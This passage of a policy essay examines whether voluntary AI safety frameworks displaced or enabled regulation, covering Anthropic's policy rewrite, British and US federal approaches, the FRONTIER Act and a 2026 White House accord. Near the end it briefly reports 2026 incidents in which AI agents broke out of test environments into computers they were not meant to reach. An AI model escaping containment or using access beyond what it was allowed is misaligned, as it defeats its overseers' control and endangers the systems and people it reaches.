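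Nobody outside the company can check his view that no one gave in to this pressure, and he may not be the best judge, since people often don't notice when such pressure affects their conclusions. Still, he was describing a fault in a policy he helped invent, which makes his account more credible than the usual corporate explanation.

Karnofsky also found that the harder target led to less work. Anthropic had made rapid progress on ASL-3, which was difficult but possible. With ASL-4 the urgency disappeared, because staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get strict safety rules by having companies promise them first, because companies can take a promise seriously when they can realistically keep it, and a law adds least in those cases.

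### Two readings of the rewrite

Critics saw the rewrite as confirming Hermle and Leicht's 2024 prediction that companies would discard inconvenient promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. On that view, whether Anthropic would pause had always depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

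Defenders reply that nobody should have expected one company to keep such a promise alone. METR's original proposal and Karnofsky's primer both included an escape clause. Karnofsky says that all his writing on if-then commitments treated policy as the route to success. On this reading, the rewrite is evidence that voluntary restraint has reached its limit and that further restraint will require a law.

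The documents support the defenders on what the designers wrote, but less so on what outsiders were led to believe. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. GovAI similarly faults the company for not correcting that impression. The impression matters more than the written terms for the claim that voluntary commitments substituted for regulation, because a legislator reassured by the promise would probably have known only the headline version. I found little sign of such reassurance in the fight over SB 1047, though reassurance of that kind might not leave a public trace.

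On both readings, a company will abandon a burdensome promise when its rivals don't share it, but the readings differ on what to expect next. If Anthropic thinks only a law can solve the problem, it should now campaign harder for one. GovAI makes this argument and judges that Anthropic has taken some steps but that its efforts "seem to lag behind what its own logic suggests".

The new policy contains some of those steps. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because competitors make the overall danger high anyway, it must report what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic also set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that get stricter as risks grow. It said its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe and whether those arguments were good enough. That regime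 would be much stronger than SB 53, but Anthropic described it as the best eventual arrangement, which is weaker than asking a legislature to pass it.

Karnofsky agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies." A commenter complained that this should have been the main message of his long post, not a single sentence two-thirds of the way through. Another replied that publishing the risks and inviting outside reviewers was a way to promote regulation. The disagreement is partly about whether developers must wait for political will or can help create it. Under its original theory, Anthropic had to help create it.

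GovAI came to view the rewrite more favourably than it had at first. It reasoned that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used the exception, or admitted that it would not pause. GovAI preferred the admission, because relying on the exception would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. That seems right as advice to Anthropic in 2026, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have let people believe the stronger version of the promise for over two years.

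### Did broken promises help the case for law?

Gallagher draws on the cases of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to argue that a publicly broken commitment could do more to bring about regulation than one kept with little notice. But she names no bill that would create the independent standard-setter she wants.

When people cited weaknesses in the voluntary system to support a specific bill, they mostly meant missing or uneven promises. Anthropic's August 2024 letter on SB 1047 and the findings in SB 53 are examples, and Wiener's complaint after the veto was about voluntary commitments in general. None of the three contains an accusation that a particular company broke a particular promise.

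The timing limits how much the later failures could have influenced the state laws. Newsom and Hochul had both signed their states' laws by the end of 2025, so the events of February 2026 can't explain either one. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a month before Newsom signed SB 53, when the bill was nearly finished.

Illinois is the only state where the timing fits a link between the broken promises and the law. Its legislature acted after all four cases, and its law added the independent audit whose absence Gallagher complains about. But the link is a fairly weak inference, because SB 1047 had included audits before any of the four cases, and Pritzker and Edly-Allen gave other reasons for the Illinois law.

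The failures had no visible effect of this kind in Washington in the first few weeks. In March 2026, a month after Anthropic's rewrite, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher.

Failed promises also help the opponents of strict laws. Karnofsky recognised that regulators might conclude from the rewrite that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. Or they might conclude that the companies' talk of strict safeguards was not serious enough to base policy on, since even Anthropic wasn't planning to adopt them alone. A lobbyist fighting a bill with fixed safeguards can now quote Anthropic, the industry's most safety-minded developer, which found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid".

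When a developer abandons a safeguard, a law requiring it also becomes more expensive for that developer. In the earlier example, a bill requires $10 million of work a year from a developer that already spends $8 million on it. If the developer cuts its own programme to $3 million, the bill adds $7 million a year to its costs instead of $2 million. The cut strengthens advocates' argument for the law but also gives the company more reason to oppose it.

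Weaker commitments could also weaken what existing laws require. GovAI worries that other developers will cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones. That would reduce their legal obligations under SB 53 and could lower the EU Code's standard of best practice.

Anthropic might have made a stronger case for binding regulation by keeping its promise to pause than by breaking it. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. It does not think a report admitting high risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks most people would see a pause as crying wolf as long as a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. No frontier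 developer has tested these predictions by stopping under its framework and asking governments to make the others stop too.

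## Where voluntary arrangements stood in for law: Britain and the US federal government

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the EU AI Act. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that companies use to build products such as chatbots. The European Parliament wanted to put duties on the developers of these models. Reuters reported that a joint paper from the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Each developer would publish a description of its model's capabilities and limitations. A company that broke its code would face no penalty at first, though the governments were open to adding penalties later.

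This was an open attempt to replace a law with company promises, and it failed within weeks. Parliament's negotiators refused to accept it, and the political agreement of December 2023 included binding duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that carried systemic risk. The Act kept codes only as a way of meeting those duties.

If-then commitments had little to do with the proposal, since Anthropic was then the only major developer with a full published framework. France and Germany were more worried about the burden on their own start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. But the episode suggests that it is hard to displace a law with promises once legislators are negotiating its final text. Neither Britain nor the US federal government had a bill at that stage when the companies made their promises.

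### Britain waits

Britain decided against an AI law before any developer had published a framework. In a March 2023 white paper, the Conservative government told existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI in their own fields, but chose not to give them legal force for the time being. Anthropic published its RSP six months later, so it can't explain that decision.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended the policy a week before the Bletchley summit, arguing that Britain shouldn't rush to regulate because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. His argument was close to METR's case for experimenting first, but he did not base it on the companies' promises. In the same speech, he said that developers should not mark their own homework and announced a government institute to test their models.

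The testing was voluntary. At the summit, several developers agreed to let governments examine new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the British institute that access. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

In its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, the government directly linked its delay in legislating to voluntary commitments. It accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, but said it would consider legislating only if it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.

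Britain's official policy thus matched the substitute claim, since the government would not legislate as long as the companies kept their promises well enough. Three months later, the technology ministry's reply to Computer Weekly about the Seoul commitments fit that policy. Nothing in the public record of SB 1047 ties inaction to voluntary commitments so closely. Still, the Conservatives had no bill to abandon, and having ruled out legislation in 2023, they would probably have found other reasons to wait.

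The policy could also have brought binding regulation closer, because a company that broke its promises would have given ministers a reason to act. Several Seoul signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework, which looks like the failure the Conservatives had described, but the Conservatives were out of office by then.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election instead promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not include a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year and that the law would make the existing voluntary testing agreements binding.

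Kyle's plan was just what the designers of if-then commitments had hoped for. Companies and officials had tried a procedure, it had begun to work, and a minister with a large majority wanted to put it into law. But in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that ministers would delay regulation by at least another year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

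None of those reasons involved the companies' promises. In late 2026 Britain still had no law of this kind. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The commitments gave one British government a reason to wait and the next a model for legislation, but economic and diplomatic worries seem to have mattered more.

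### From White House promises to an executive order

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises included testing their models before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. The White House presented the commitments as a beginning, saying it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation.

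Biden issued the order on 30 October. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. This made some of the companies' July promises compulsory much faster than anything in Karnofsky's timeline.

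But the order mainly required reporting and did not make companies adopt particular safeguards or stop if a model reached a dangerous capability. Its requirements were also no harder to withdraw than a company's own framework, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. Donald Trump cancelled this one on his first day in office in January 2025.

The July promises may have reduced the pressure on Congress. OpenAI and CalChamber later cited them in arguing that California should leave the subject to the federal government. But Congress was not close to passing a frontier AI law in 2023. Its most ambitious proposal, a licensing scheme that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined that September, never reached a vote.

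### Washington against the states

After Trump took office, much of the federal argument was about whether to stop states from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). With no federal law in place, the moratorium would have left developers bound mostly by their own promises on catastrophic risk. The vote was therefore a setback for anyone who wanted self-regulation, but it did not show what senators thought of safety frameworks, because much of the opposition came from people who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on musicians' control of their own voices.

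Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

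This policy affected a small Utah bill, HB 286, written by a Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most of its duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers could have sued.

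A state House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia, its sponsor, then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent and plans to reintroduce the bill.

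HB 286 required little more than the large developers already did, so by the argument about compliance costs, resistance should have been weak, and the developers may well have offered little. The resistance that mattered came from the White House, which objected to state regulation as such. A company's readiness to comply does not answer that objection. The administration publicly cited American leadership and the cost of fifty different sets of rules, not how well companies were regulating themselves.

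In a state with no frontier AI law, blocking a proposed one leaves the developer's own framework as the main safeguard. Voluntary commitments can therefore stand in for law even when they aren't the reason it is missing.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Congress began to draft a binding federal rule in 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in a document that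 the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

Advocacy groups and state lawmakers opposed the draft. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the current minimum for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Both the federal bill and the state laws it threatened were built around the same company frameworks.

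The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft, and on 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the parts on frontier models as H.R. 9925. That bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows heavily from California law, and its duty on large developers to publish and follow a framework repeats SB 53's wording. Congress seems to have drawn on the companies' frameworks mainly through the state laws that had already copied them.

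The bill adds three things that California's law lacks: minimum requirements written by a federal official, outside judgment of whether a framework is good enough, and a government power to stop a model.

| | Company frameworks | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | The developer sets them | The developer sets them, subject to federal minimum requirements for frameworks |
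| When a model reaches a threshold | Ranges from a promised halt to safeguards chosen case by case | The developer follows its own framework |
| Acceptable risk | The developer decides, if it addresses the question at all | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Outside checks | At the developer's discretion | A yearly compliance audit, and for the largest developers an assessment of adequacy at least every six months |
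| Who can order a halt | The company's leaders | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Changes to the framework | The developer may rewrite or withdraw it | The developer may rewrite it within the federal minimum, and must justify significant changes within 30 days |
| Consequences of a breach | Mainly damage to its reputation | Up to $1 million a day per violation, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

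The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois and tests only whether a developer has followed its own document. For the assessment, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The government would license these organisations and would have to revoke the licence of any that passed inadequate safeguards. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed private bodies.

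Under the FRONTIER Act, these organisations would apply a generous standard that lets a developer justify more danger by promising more benefits. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. If its expected benefits are $500 billion, the model could pass because the benefits outweigh the risk. The kind of fixed limit Campos wanted would instead reject a reactor design that is too dangerous, however much electricity it would generate.

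The emergency power is the part most like the "then" in an if-then commitment. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The secretary could tie the restriction to "specified safeguards or security measures". In Karnofsky's weapons example, the secretary could forbid release until both safeguards were in place.

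A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, so a model could stay off the market for about four and a half months before the secretary had to make a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. People who deliberately defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Unlike a developer with a tripwire set in advance, the secretary would act only once the danger was present or impending, and could choose not to act. But a company couldn't waive the secretary's order, whereas it can decide that its own tripwire doesn't apply, as xAI did with its coding model. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders but make safety depend heavily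 on one cabinet member.

The bill also has gaps. To count as "large", a developer needs at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research but sold almost nothing would not have to publish a framework, although an emergency order could still apply to it. The bill's ban on misleading statements is also narrower than California's. It covers only statements a developer knows are wrong in the report it publishes with each new model, so it would not cover a false claim in a voluntary policy like Anthropic's RSP.

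That gap matters because states could not make up for the federal minimum if it turned out to be weak. The bill's preemption clause would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the preemption. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

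On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that changed this to floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

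At the end of November she had not released the full text. The original bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November but was still awaiting a committee vote, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. At a 1 December conference described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia said he was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one either.

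### The Accord of September 2026

While Congress drafted legislation, the Trump administration relied on requests to companies. In early June it issued an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to examine a model before release.

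On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

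There is a fair amount of circumstantial evidence that he offered the Accord in place of legislation. Two weeks earlier he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Accord also partly overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, which had been in committee for two months. Both provide for outside auditors, but only the bill would let a court punish a company that refused to hire one. But the White House had asked Congress for a national standard in March, so it was not opposed to every federal law. The Accord looks more like an alternative to strict regulation in general than a reply to this bill.

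If the Accord was meant to reduce demand for a law, it had little visible success. It included most of the leading American developers, which should have helped if Malhotra and colleagues' findings apply to AI. Seven weeks later, Trahan proposed a stricter bill than the one she had introduced in July. But an election had come in between, so the stricter bill is weak evidence of the Accord's own effect.

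### What the companies asked for

Two of the Accord's signatories had already called for binding federal rules. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a size threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

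This went far beyond what Anthropic had been willing to accept in SB 1047 two years earlier. Amodei attributed the change to developments in the technology. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Transparency was meant to produce the evidence for a better law. He thought that evidence now existed, above all in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments and banks.

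This is the stepping-stone argument, made by someone who believes the approach worked. Amodei's support for the proposal is also better evidence than Anthropic's support for SB 53, which required the company to do what it already did. Anthropic's own policy gives no outsider the power to stop a release, so easy compliance can't be his reason for wanting an outsider to have it. GovAI had complained that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for, and the proposal partly answers that complaint. But Amodei was endorsing his own company's proposal rather than a bill with a scheduled vote, and a rule that binds every developer would also protect Anthropic from less careful rivals.

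His second reason for the earlier caution was political. He wrote that measures such as transparency laws were not enough, but "they have felt like all that was possible". If that is right, the modest laws of 2025 reflected what legislators would accept at the time, and the frameworks did not displace anything stronger. Critics would reply that Anthropic had helped limit what seemed possible by arguing for a weaker SB 1047.

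OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This is fairly consistent with its earlier opposition to SB 1047, which it based on the view that Washington should regulate frontier AI. A national rule can introduce regulation, remove state regulation, or do both, depending on how strict it is and whether state laws stay in force.

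The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, stressed uniformity more. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that "the real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" The association's economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, most of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Schruers also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one. That request is reasonable after the trouble Anthropic had with its own thresholds, but it could postpone audits for years.

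The AI industry funded both sides in the elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports one national standard instead of many state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies that had made similar promises, and whose leaders said they wanted a federal law, were helping to fund opposing campaigns over what that law should contain. As in the fight over SB 1047, having a framework was a poor guide to a company's politics.

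### Why Washington moved in 2026

The most obvious explanation is a series of security incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of test environments and into computers they were not supposed to reach. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited one that had happened "just this week" in a statement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later said Congress had to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases.

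The July incidents can't have started the process. The June draft already contained safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent verification organisations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, and Amodei's essay also came out before the incidents. They probably made an existing bill more urgent and made it harder for OpenAI to hold its position without supporting some kind of rule.

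Public opinion had favoured regulation for years without producing a federal law, so it can't by itself explain the timing. It became harder to ignore in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

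That question combines two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and someone angry about electricity prices may have no opinion on biological weapons or safety frameworks. The elections also came too late to explain the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. They are a much more plausible explanation for Trahan's switch to floor preemption, which she announced sixteen days after the vote, when her party no longer needed Republican help to pass a bill in the next House. But campaign groups and state lawmakers had been attacking the preemption clause since June, and she might have given way to them anyway.

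The frameworks don't explain the timing either, since most of them had existed for more than a year. The FRONTIER Act has no findings that credit them, and none of its six sponsors mentioned them when announcing it. The frameworks did influence the bill's text. When Congress wanted a frontier AI bill, the available model was a published framework with audits added, much as the toy standard was ready when the recalls came in 2007.

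Some politicians also sought laws that were not based on company frameworks. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and let the government order them to do so. Scott Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. The bill based on company frameworks is the one that attracted sponsors from both parties before the election. Supporters of if-then commitments can take that as a sign that the commitments made a federal law easier to agree on, while critics can say that they gave Congress something milder to agree on than a pause.
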